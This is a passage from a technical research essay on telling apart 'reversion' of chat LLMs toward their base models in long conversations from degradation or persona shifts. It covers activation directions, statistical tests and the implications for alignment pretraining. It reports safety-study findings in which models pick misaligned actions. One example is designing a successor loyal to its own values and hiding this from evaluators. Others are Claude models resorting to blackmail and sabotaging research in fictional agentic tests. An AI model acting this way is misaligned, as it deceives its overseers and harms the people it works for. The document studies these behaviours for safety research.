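Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, separated these two effects in a study of advice-giving models. Applied to a chat model and its base, the same algebra is

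$$h_{\text{chat}}(y_{\text{chat}}) - h_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{base}}) = \big[h_{\text{chat}}(y_{\text{chat}}) - h_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{chat}})\big] + \big[h_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{chat}}) - h_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{base}})\big]$$

where $h_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{chat}})$ is the base model's average activation while it reads the chat model's text. The bracket with one text and two networks shows what post-training changed inside the model. The other bracket shows how the base model's activations differ between assistant-style prose and its own, which would be there even if post-training had never happened.

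A retrained model can seem either unchanged or clearly different depending on which network processes its replies. Kumar and colleagues retrained Olmo 3 7B's chat model on advice that matched human advisers' approach. When the original chat model processed the retrained model's replies, their average score on the Assistant Axis was only 0.06 standard deviations lower than for its own replies. When the retrained model processed those same replies, it scored 0.63 standard deviations below the original.

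A reversion test should therefore use the difference between the two networks on identical plain text, which is also how *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares a model with its fine-tuned version. It is better to measure the reply tokens, and separately the last token before the reply, because averaging over a long user message could hide the difference. Laubrock found that post-training changed activations on the text being judged very little, and mostly reorganized those at the position where the model gives its answer.

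### Projecting onto both directions

No published study appears to have used both directions on long conversations. A test could work as follows:

1. Compute $d$ from a fixed set of replies in fresh contexts, running the same plain text through both models. Include replies by both models and by people.
2. Compute the Assistant Axis $a$ for the chat model, also in plain text.
3. Choose a layer by setting the chat model's score on $d$ to the base model's average and checking whether its next-token predictions move toward the base model's. Use different texts from those in step 1.
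4. Run another fixed set of replies through both models, after filler and after the real conversation, and project the activations onto $d$ and $a$.
5. Repeat step 4 with replies that the chat model writes after each context, to catch changes of character that appear only in its own words.

Step 3 replaces the score instead of removing it, because the base model's average score on $d$ may not be zero. Kumar and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to test their directions.

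Step 4 has to include the base model because its score can also change. Suppose that after filler the chat model scores 10 on $d$ and the base model scores 4. If the scores after the real conversation are 7 and 4, the chat model has moved halfway to the base model. If they are 7 and 1, both models' scores have dropped by 3, and the gap is still 6. If they are 10 and 7, the gap has halved, but only the base model has moved.

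The table shows what each combination would suggest. "Toward base" means that the chat model's own movement has narrowed the gap on $d$.

| Assistant Axis | Chat-minus-base direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | Little change | No drift that these directions can detect |
| Rises from a low score | Little change | An assigned role is fading |
| Falls | Little change | The model has taken up another character, with post-training largely intact |
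| Little change | Toward base | Reversion while the transcript still supports the Assistant |
| Falls | Toward base | Reversion together with a new character, or overlap between the directions |

Overlap between $a$ and $d$ can be enough to create the last pattern. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, a fall of 10 units along the axis also lowers the score on $d$ by 3, even if nothing else has changed. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes the same problem when steering a model, and estimates how much random features move the score through overlap alone. In a drift study, researchers can subtract from $d$ its component along $a$ and project onto what remains. If the movement toward the base model disappears, the change of character was enough to explain it.

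In therapy-like conversations, the share of replies that are constructively supportive could help distinguish a return to base-model behavior from a shift to another character. Kumar and colleagues found that 27% of the Olmo 3 7B base model's replies to people seeking advice were constructively supportive, compared with 74% for the final chat model. If reversion caused the drift, the chat model's share should fall toward the base model's share after the same conversation. A chat model that became an increasingly devoted companion might instead endorse the user's harmful plans, which Kumar and colleagues count separately from constructive support.

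### Where the internal test may fail

A direction in a model's internal representations can change meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness and another in which the model described itself as a god. The direction reversed for questions about those topics, so false answers scored as true, but it stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. In a scripted argument over whether the model was conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the model took each side.

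Philosophical discussions about AI also produced some of the largest drift on the Assistant Axis, so part of that drift may reflect a change in what the axis measures. To check, researchers can recompute both directions after the long conversation and compare them with the originals. If the cosine similarity is low, scores from different points in the conversation are not comparable. Probes unrelated to the conversation should be safer. The reversals were weaker in Gemma 3 12B and nearly absent in Gemma 3 4B, so small models may be less affected.

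Steering does not reliably avoid this problem. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

Calibrating a score based on activations is harder than calibrating one based on next-token predictions, because the logit mixtures from the calibration test combine the outputs of two separate networks and have no activations of their own. Averaging the chat and base models' parameters in known proportions would give a single network to measure, as long as it still wrote competent text. Measuring noisy copies of the chat model would show whether ordinary damage also moves the score toward the base model.

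Even if $d$ is a good direction, the score on it can fail to detect reversion. Post-training may have shifted the chat model's activations by a constant amount that has little effect on its output. A conversation doesn't change the parameters, so this shift could remain at turn 100 even if the model's predictions had become identical to the base model's. If the predictions move toward the base model's and the score on $d$ does not, the predictions are the better evidence, because reversion is defined by them.

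## Combining the measurements into a verdict

Reversion is a change in next-token predictions, so when the measurements conflict, the verdict should usually rest on the reversion coefficient λ and the residual. The other measures help explain a change or show that an apparent change isn't real.

The table lists what each hypothesis predicts for the chat model after a real conversation, compared with the same model after filler of the same length. Nobody appears to have made all six measurements on the same conversations, so the table does not include observed results.

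| Hypothesis | λ | Residual | Document loss | Style | Refusals | Activation directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Rises | Small | Falls toward base | More like human text | Lost where the base complies | Toward base on $d$ |
| Generic degradation | Near 0 or falsely positive | Large | Rises | Less overlap with human text | Change regardless of the base | No reliable pattern |
| Return to the default persona | Near 0 | Shrinks as the role fades | Little change | Back to assistant prose | Back to the default rate | Assistant Axis score rises |
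| Shift to another character | Unpredictable | Usually large | Little change | Fits the character | Fit the character | Assistant Axis score falls |
| Base model moved, chat model did not | 0 | 0 | Chat unchanged, gap may change | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only the base's scores move |

In the row for the default persona, the path used to fit λ starts from the chat model in a fresh context with no system prompt. A role-playing model begins far from that point, so its residual is large from the start.

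### Which cells separate which hypotheses

Document loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts human-written text on average, best separates reversion from degradation because the two hypotheses predict opposite changes in it. The residual also helps, but λ alone does not, because flattening, like reversion, can raise λ. Detector scores and refusals can fall under either hypothesis.

A new character and a damaged model can both leave a large residual. Document loss is again better for telling them apart, because playing a character shouldn't make a model much worse at predicting unrelated prose. Telling a new character from reversion is harder, because a character who talks like a forum user could also raise λ and lower the detector scores. That distinction has to rest mainly on the residual and the chat-minus-base direction $d$.

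The bottom row is the easiest to mistake for reversion, so researchers should first check whether the chat model's own predictions have moved. If those predictions have barely moved, the residual's share of the movement is a meaningless ratio of two tiny numbers.

Agreement among several columns is also weaker evidence than it seems, because λ, document loss and the branching factor all come from next-token probabilities, and a simple change in confidence could shift all three. Such a change is less likely to affect the request-by-request comparison of refusals.

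### Conversations as the units of analysis

Suppose researchers ask 25 probe questions after each of 20 conversations. They have 500 answers, but answers that follow the same transcript tend to shift together. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model evaluation:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of answers per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same conversation. With $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 8.2, so the 500 answers give about as much information as 61 independent ones.

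Correcting for dependence between turns in the same conversation can change conclusions. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) analyzed 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Of the 81 associations that were significant when all turns were treated as independent, 47 remained significant after the correction. In held-out data, 57% of the associations that remained significant replicated, compared with 30% of those that were significant only without the correction. The conversations came from five users, so the exact rates may not generalize.

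The simplest remedy is to fit one λ to all the probes in a conversation, then subtract the λ fitted to the matching filler context. Each conversation then contributes a single difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences like these because variation that affects both conditions cancels out. In one of its examples, where two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

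Researchers can compute a confidence interval by resampling whole conversations, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does with clusters of related test items. Resampling doesn't make up for having very few conversations. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that standard intervals fail on small clustered datasets, and considers a Bayesian model of the clusters as an alternative.

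### Thresholds set in advance

If researchers choose the cutoff for "a large residual" after seeing the results, they can get almost any verdict they like. The cutoffs should come from the calibration runs on mixtures of the two models and noisy copies of the chat model. For example, the threshold for λ could be the value that only 5% of noisy copies exceed.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach to check whether a company is running a model correctly. It collects scores from every acceptable setup, including different types of GPU, and flags only results outside the range of those scores. A wider range makes the test less sensitive. For one Qwen3 model, pooling runs from two types of GPU made it hard to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. This is another reason to use the same hardware throughout a drift study.

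Measuring six columns at five context lengths gives at least 30 tests. Even if nothing had changed, an average of at least 1.5 of them would be significant at the 5% level. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of 30 p-values with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It also helps to name λ and the residual at the longest context as the main results before the study starts.

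### Why finding no difference is not enough

Finding no significant difference between a chat model's late replies and its base model's doesn't show that the chat model has fully reverted. With only twelve conversations, the test could easily miss a real difference for lack of data. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, also describe the opposite problem. With enough data, an ordinary test will eventually reject the hypothesis that two distributions are the same, even if they differ too little to matter.

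An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. It assumes that the two distributions differ by at least a margin fixed in advance, and rejects this only if the data show a smaller difference. Liu and Gandy develop such tests for whole distributions. Their version based on a normal approximation makes too many false claims of equivalence when the margin is small. Their bootstrap version makes fewer but is less powerful.

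An interval is enough to assess λ. If the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05, researchers can conclude at the 5% level that average movement along the path is smaller than 0.05 in either direction. To claim complete reversion, they would need an interval close to 1 and a small residual.

Showing that λ is close to zero takes a lot of data. If λ varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 70 conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting an average λ of 0.1. If the true average is zero, it would take about 310 conversations to have an 80% chance of showing that it is within 0.05 of zero. The margin should reflect what matters in practice, such as the smallest share of the base model that visibly changes refusals in the calibration mixtures.

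### The kernel two-sample test

Some models return only text. Researchers can then sample replies and test whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test to check whether companies were serving the Llama models they advertised:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and sample around 10 replies per prompt from each model, at the same temperature.
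2. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the kernel $k$, a measure of similarity.
3. Compare the similarity within each set to the similarity between the sets. For replies $y, y'$ from one model and $z, z'$ from the other, the maximum mean discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

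4. Shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recompute the discrepancy. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

If two replies from the same model match at 12 positions on average, and replies from different models match at 9, the discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. (Gao and colleagues use a rescaled version of the count.)

The test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking and several kinds of reduced numerical precision. It nearly always distinguished between different models, but its power was only about 75% for some closely related Llama models.

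Other studies found the test weaker on small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that its power stayed below 20% for smaller models with reduced precision. For larger models, its power fell to about 5%, the false-alarm rate, when only a fifth of the replies came from the altered version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tried the test on 290 altered versions of five open models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.670, while a test using log-probabilities scored 0.915. A chat model probably differs from its base much more than most of these altered versions differ from their originals, but slight drift could be just as hard to detect.

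For a drift study, the shuffling in step 4 needs to change so that the conversation remains the unit. All replies that follow one conversation should swap labels, as a block, with the replies that follow its filler version.

A significant result would still show only that the replies had changed. To test the direction, researchers could adapt a method that Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, developed for image generators. It asks which of two sets of samples is closer to a third. Here the third set would come from the base model, and the statistic would be

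$$\mathrm{MMD}(\text{base}, \text{chat after filler}) - \mathrm{MMD}(\text{base}, \text{chat after conversation})$$

A positive value means the conversation brought the chat model's replies closer to the base model's. Flattening could also produce a positive value, so the noisy copies need the same test. The comparison should use base-model replies sampled both after the conversation and after filler, because two models given the same transcript may both reuse its vocabulary.

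### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one reply per prompt from the model under test, plus a reference model that they run themselves:

1. For each of 100 prompts, sample one reply from the tested model and 100 from the reference model.
2. Look up each token's rank in the reference model's predictions, and average the logarithms of the ranks over the reply. Predictable replies get low scores.
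3. Record the fraction $r$ of the reference replies that score lower than the tested reply, breaking ties at random.
4. Sort the $n$ fractions from $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(n)}$. If the models are the same, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n} \right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

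Zhu and colleagues report statistical power averaged over every possible share of replies from an altered model. For models stored at 4 bits per parameter, this average was 0.39 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.59 for Mistral 7B. At 8 bits it was about 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral, no better than the false-alarm rate. Hidden system prompts designed to remove safety behavior were much easier to detect, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

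The rank-based test suits a drift study because each conversation can supply one tested reply, which avoids dependent answers. The reference would be the base model given the same transcript. Replies stuck in a loop would probably fall near 0, because the base model finds them very predictable, and garbled replies near 1. An even spread is consistent with complete reversion but doesn't prove it, since quite different replies can have the same average log-rank. A model that sometimes loops and sometimes produces garbage could also show a fairly even spread.

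The kernel test also reacts to trivial differences in format. One company's service dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted the text by one character. Zhu and colleagues found that the kernel test flagged this service every time, but only 21% of the time after they restored the space. The rank-based test hardly reacted even before the correction.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) offers a simpler method for a single behavior such as refusal. The test gives two models the same prompts, one at a time, scores the replies, and stops once there is strong enough evidence that the models differ by more than a preset tolerance. If it never stops, the models may still differ.

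### Models without a public base

Without the base model, researchers can't calculate the direction $d$, λ, the gap in document loss, or the residual from the path to the base. They can still show that a closed model's replies changed, that the change exceeds what filler produces, and that detectors rate the later text as more human. These results are consistent with reversion, but the model could also produce them by adopting a new, casual character.

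Another company's base model is a poor substitute for the chat model's own. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually write more alike than models of similar size from different families, which suggests that training data strongly affects how a model writes. If a chat model's outputs move toward those of an unrelated base model, the cause could just be that its prose is getting plainer.

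Closed models can also change during a study. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. If researchers ran all the fresh contexts in one week and the long conversations in the next, a model update could look like drift. Alternating the two conditions prevents this.

Developers have their own base models. Marks and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model for the coin-flip comparison, so Anthropic could run the full test and publish the results without releasing that model.

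### A mixed case

Suppose researchers replay 60 conversations through Olmo 3 7B and its base model. The table below gives invented results, with 95% intervals in brackets. Its other columns give the results expected, based on the calibration runs and the earlier arguments, if only one process is operating.

| Measure | Result | Reversion alone | Degradation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.41 (0.33–0.49) | Above 0.15 | Below 0.15 |
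| Residual, share of movement | 28% (21–35%) | Below 10% | Above 70% |
| Chat model's document loss | 2.70 (2.67–2.73) | At most 2.61 | Above 2.73 |
| Share of texts flagged as AI | 96% → 78% | Falls | May fall |
| Overlap with human text | No clear change | Rises | Falls |
| Lost refusals: base refuses / complies | 7 / 17 | 0 / 24 | About 12 / 12 |
| Chat model's score on $d$ (base stays at 4) | 10 → 7.5 | Falls | No reliable pattern |
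| Assistant Axis score | No clear change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

λ is well above anything the noisy copies produced, so degradation alone is a poor explanation. But the residual is too large for reversion alone. The three-token example shows how both can happen together. If a chat model moves 40% of the way to its base and then has 30% of its distribution replaced by uniform noise, its probabilities become 0.39, 0.49 and 0.12. The fitted λ is 0.41 and the residual is 28% of the movement. The garbage token's probability has risen to 12%, compared with about 3% at the closest point on the path.

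Document loss by itself would be misleading because it makes the chat model look almost unchanged. The base model's loss rose from 2.40 to 2.43 after the conversation, so a chat model that started at 2.70 and had not drifted should be at about 2.73. The observed loss was 2.70. A model that has moved 41% of the way to its base should have a loss of at most 0.59 × 2.73 + 0.41 × 2.43 ≈ 2.61. The extra 0.09 nats suggests damage that cancels most of the improvement from reversion.

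That step assumes the model reverted as much on documents as on the probe questions, which may be wrong. The calibration mixtures with added noise offer a check. If one combination of base-model share and noise reproduces λ, the residual and the document loss together, a mixed verdict has good support.

Averages could also hide two separate groups. For example, 25 of the conversations might have caused nearly complete reversion while the other 35 only damaged the model. Plotting λ against the residual for each conversation would reveal such a split, and the verdict should then describe the groups separately.

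With fewer conversations, the interval for λ might have run from −0.05 to 0.87. The best estimate would still be 0.41, but the verdict would have to be "inconclusive".

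## What each result would imply for alignment pretraining

Alignment pretraining tries to give a base model good dispositions before post-training begins. How much those dispositions matter late in a conversation depends on the kind of drift that long conversations cause. Researchers could test this with a public set of models that differ mainly in how their pretraining data depicted AI.

### The models and their misalignment rates

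Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to know whether reading about badly behaved AIs makes a model behave badly when it acts as an AI assistant. Their main comparison has four conditions:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, including whatever people had written about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text without documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI or hostile non-human minds. The list flagged about 9% of the pretraining data.
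- **Misalignment added:** unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AIs choose a harmful action. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
- **Alignment added:** unfiltered text plus a similar amount of synthetic documents in which AIs face the same situations and behave well.

Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misalignment rate is how often a model picks the bad action, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the actions.

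On 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, the base models' misalignment rates were 45% for unfiltered data, 31% for filtered data, 51% with misalignment added and 9% with alignment added. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, so the models may partly have been recalling the documents. On 1,503 textbook-based questions with no matching documents, the rates were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order. Compared with unfiltered data, adding alignment documents still lowered the rate on these questions, but adding misalignment documents no longer raised it.

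Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates on the article-based questions became 34%, 28%, 21% and 9%. The alignment-added model kept its advantage. Surprisingly, the misalignment-added model did better than the unfiltered one, perhaps because post-training can more easily suppress behavior that a model already represents clearly.

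### What each kind of drift predicts

If long contexts cause reversion, each chat model should move toward the rate of its own base model. Let $c$ be the chat model's rate in a fresh context and $b$ the base model's rate. If the rates mix in proportion, a chat model that has moved a fraction $r$ of the way has the rate

$$m = (1-r)\,c + r\,b$$

Halfway reversion would take the unfiltered model from 34% to about 39% and leave the alignment-added model at 9%.

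If the drift is degradation instead, a model that can no longer follow the question will guess, picking the bad option 50% of the time whatever its pretraining data contained. If the model has returned to its default persona and stopped following its system prompt, it should produce a third set of scores, matching those Tice and colleagues measured without a system prompt.

The table adds two models that received the synthetic documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end of base training. The base, chat and last columns show measured rates, and the two "halfway" columns are calculated from them. All numbers are percentages.

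| Training data | Base | Chat | Halfway to base | Halfway to guessing | Chat, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 34 | 39 | 42 | 35 |
| Filtered | 31 | 28 | 29 | 39 | 31 |
| Misalignment added throughout | 51 | 21 | 36 | 35 | 27 |
| Alignment added throughout | 9 | 9 | 9 | 30 | 13 |
| Misalignment added at the end | 74 | 43 | 58 | 46 | 46 |
| Alignment added at the end | 1 | 9 | 5 | 30 | 15 |

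The unfiltered model is nearly useless by itself, since a rise to 40% would fit either reversion or guessing. The model with misalignment added throughout should show a large rise under reversion, but its base rate is so close to 50% that guessing would produce about the same rise. Testing the model with alignment added throughout would reveal guessing but couldn't distinguish reversion from no drift.

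The models with documents added at the end are more informative. Strong reversion would push the misalignment version above 50%, which could not result from guessing. The alignment version should behave better as the conversation grows, which would be very hard to explain as damage.

Running the test without a system prompt would avoid the complication of the prompt's influence fading. It would then also be useful to test a model that saw the alignment documents only during midtraining. Without a system prompt, that model's rate is 24% and its base model's is 6%. Drifting halfway back to the base model would lower the rate to 15%, while drifting halfway to random guessing (50%) would raise it to 37%.

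Tice and colleagues trained eleven base models with matching chat models, so researchers could fit one equation to all of them:

$$\Delta_i = r\,(b_i - c_i) + g\,(50 - c_i)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in model $i$'s rate between filler and a real conversation of the same length, and $g$ is the fraction of the way the model has moved toward guessing. The rate $c_i$ should be measured in the filler condition. With $r = 0.4$ and $g = 0.1$, for example, the unfiltered model's rate would rise by about 5 points, and the rate of the model with alignment documents in midtraining would fall by about 5 points.

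### Limits of the test

The base and chat rates come from different prompts. The base models were given "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)" and completed a line that began an answer, while the chat models answered in a chat format. The unfiltered base model's rate was 45%. The unfiltered chat model's rate was 34% when its system prompt included the words "helpful, honest, and harmless", but 41% when the prompt described it only as an AI assistant. Much of the gap between the base and chat rates may therefore come from those words rather than from post-training. A drift study should give both models the same plain text and measure both rates again.

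The test should also measure how often the base model chooses the bad option after the same conversation. The alignment prior is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when it acts as a given persona. After fifty good replies, even the unfiltered base model might seldom choose the bad option, which would leave the chat model little misaligned behavior to revert to.

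The rate of bad answers also doesn't have to change in proportion to the mixture. If a chat model gives the bad option a probability of 5% and its base model gives it 90%, an even mixture of their logits gives it about 41%. A score that counts only the preferred answer would show no change, because the good option is still preferred. Mixing each pair's logits in known proportions, as in the calibration test, would show how the rate changes.

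The models' context window is 16,384 tokens, which allows a fairly long chat but not a day of work with a coding agent. DPO used sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so its effects may weaken beyond that length simply because it included no longer examples. This weakening could still be reversion toward the base model, but it might not occur in models whose preference training used longer sequences.

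Choosing between two letters is also quite different from taking actions. Tice and colleagues note that their models are too weak for realistic tests with tools. They also trained each model only once, so a difference between two models could be partly due to chance in training.

An earlier result that didn't hold up is a good reason for caution. A version of *Alignment Pretraining* posted on the Alignment Forum described almost exactly the pattern in the "halfway to base" column. After further training on about 120 million tokens of Python problems and multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered and misalignment-added models returned to their base rates, while the alignment-added model stayed aligned. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with more data and a slightly different mix, and they added a note saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the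 later paper, 728 million tokens of such training left the models close to their post-trained rates.

That result counts against elasticity, the proposed tendency of models to move back toward pretraining when fine-tuned further, at least for these models. It doesn't rule out reversion in long conversations. But a plausible pattern across four models can fail to replicate, so a drift study should repeat any positive result on new transcripts.

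### If the verdict is reversion

If a chat model reverts toward its base model's distribution as a conversation gets longer, its behavior would depend increasingly on the alignment prior, which is how the base model predicts an AI would act.

If long-context drift moves outputs toward the base model's distribution, safety tests in a fresh context could rank models in the wrong order. After post-training, the misalignment-added model has a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered one (21% against 34%). If both moved toward their base models' rates by the same fraction, the two rates would meet about two-thirds of the way, after which the misalignment-added model would be worse. Developers would need to test the base model as well as the post-trained one.

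Reversion would also affect the choice of when to add the good examples. The chat model's rate was 9% whether they were added throughout pretraining or at the end, but the base model's rate was 9% in the first case and 1% in the second. Any amount of reversion would favor adding them at the end on these questions.

The case for alignment pretraining doesn't depend on this result. In a fresh context, the alignment-added model's rate is 24 points below the unfiltered model's. Halfway reversion would widen the gap to about 30 points, so most of the benefit exists without any drift.

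Post-training would still matter if the tests found reversion toward the base model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they acted as agents. Nearly all of the relevant safety training had used ordinary chats without tools. The researchers hypothesize that a model falls back on its pretraining prior in situations that safety training did not cover, in this case by treating the scenario as the start of a dramatic story about an AI.

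Very long conversations could be another gap in the coverage of safety training. If so, developers could close it by placing safety training examples after long conversations. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar for agents by adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to their chat-based training environments. Misalignment in the agentic tests then fell faster, even though the tools were never needed.

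The evidence that chat models fall back on the base model's prior is indirect. Training the base model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment, which fits this hypothesis. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the stories improved the Assistant itself and the chat model never reverted to the prior. Comparing the chat model's predictions with the base model's in the same scenario would distinguish the two explanations, but the published results don't include this comparison.

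### If the verdict is generic degradation

Better dispositions do little for a model that can't keep track of the conversation. If the models with and without alignment documents both moved halfway toward random guessing, the 24-point difference between them would shrink to about 12 points. The remedy would be better long-context training, and the document-loss test would help show where to apply it.

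If the base model degrades along with the chat model, the weakness comes from base training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a model midtrained on 256,000-token sequences. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, it came within about five points of a comparison model with a dedicated long-context stage at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but trailed by 14 points at 256,000. After the same dedicated stage, it beat the comparison model at every length from 64,000 tokens up. So midtraining, which alignment researchers already use to add good examples, can also partly reduce degradation.

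If only the chat model degrades, its post-training probably had too few long conversations. *TurnWise* (2026) tested this on Olmo 3 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 13.9 points lower on the last turn of a conversation than on comparable single-turn requests. Adding 10,000 multi-turn conversations to the training data reduced the gap to 1.0 point. A strong model wrote the earlier replies in the test, so the tested model's own mistakes in earlier turns could not explain the gap.

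The gain was much smaller at the next stage, DPO, where adding multi-turn data reduced the gap from 5.4 points to 4.7. These tests measured reply quality, so they don't show whether the same training would also keep a model's values stable.

### If the model returns to its default persona

Post-training creates the default persona, so it is the natural place to fix a model that returns to that persona too early. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models gradually stopped following constraints that users had set and went back to their usual response patterns. The alignment prior matters here only insofar as it affects what the default persona is like.

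A return to the default is sometimes welcome, such as when a user has assigned a harmful role, but it's a problem when the forgotten instruction was a safety rule. In the models of Tice and colleagues, removing the helpful, honest and harmless prompt raised the misalignment rate from 9% to 13% when alignment documents were included throughout pretraining, and from 9% to 15% when they were included at the end. The unfiltered model's rate rose only from 34% to 35%. The system prompt therefore still helped models with a good prior, but even without it their misalignment rates were far lower than the unfiltered model's rate with it.

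Developers can train models to keep following instructions for longer. *DIAL* (2026) tests a method for making a model express a chosen concept in its replies. Over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation, the method scored 0.65 points lower than when the same requests were given on their own. Putting earlier conversation turns before half of the training requests raised the overall score at turn 10 from 0.75 to at least 1.33.

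The same training did not work for a variant of the method that states the concept in the prompt text. When the concept appeared only in the first turn, this variant lost it from the second turn on and scored 0.12 at turn 10. Long training examples may therefore not be enough if the instruction is only one line in a growing text.

### If the model shifts to another character

If drift is a shift of character, the whole range of characters in the pretraining data would matter. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and that patterns from pretraining and post-training fill in the missing details. On this view, a long emotional conversation could gradually fill them in with the habits of a romantic partner or a mystic.

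Most alignment pretraining improves only one character. The 9% base rate is for a model told that it is an AI, and the rate might be quite different for a character that no longer thinks of itself as one. Tice and colleagues found that their documents had little effect on five broad personality traits, including agreeableness, so the improvement seems fairly narrow.

Kutasov and colleagues varied the AI's name in one of their scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the name wasn't Claude. Some of the good behavior it learned in post-training was evidently tied to the character named Claude.

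Kutasov and colleagues tried to improve other characters too by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail or the other test scenarios, yet misalignment in those scenarios fell significantly. In other experiments, adding about 12,000 stories whose characters set healthy boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations lowered misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Such stories seem especially relevant to drift in emotional conversations, but the tests included no long ones.

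Fiction worked less well for Tice and colleagues, who rewrote public-domain novels such as Huckleberry Finn to include a kind AI companion. The resulting models did much worse on the misalignment questions than models trained on documents about specific dilemmas. The companion stories used many tokens on plot and scenery, while Anthropic's stories described the characters' reasons for acting well. Anthropic's models were also more capable, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

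In practice, a drift study would identify which characters a model drifts into and then measure the base model's alignment prior for each. A base model with a good prior for "AI assistant" but a bad one for "devoted companion" would be poorly prepared for drift from the first character to the second.

### Whether the prior survives post-training

All of these implications are weaker if later training erases what alignment pretraining put in. The evidence on this is mixed.

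OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports the most discouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, a second copy on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

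The three models ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic chat tests, the aligned and misaligned versions mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with no added documents. The three models' average scores on the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

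This is fairly strong evidence that these particular documents don't reliably improve behavior far from the situations they describe. It is weaker evidence against alignment pretraining in general. OpenAI notes that other kinds of documents, more of them, or an earlier start might work better, and the lack of safety training makes the setup unlike a normal product.

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) asked how easily later training can override a motive learned in midtraining. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading ships by either following a charter of fair rules or picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

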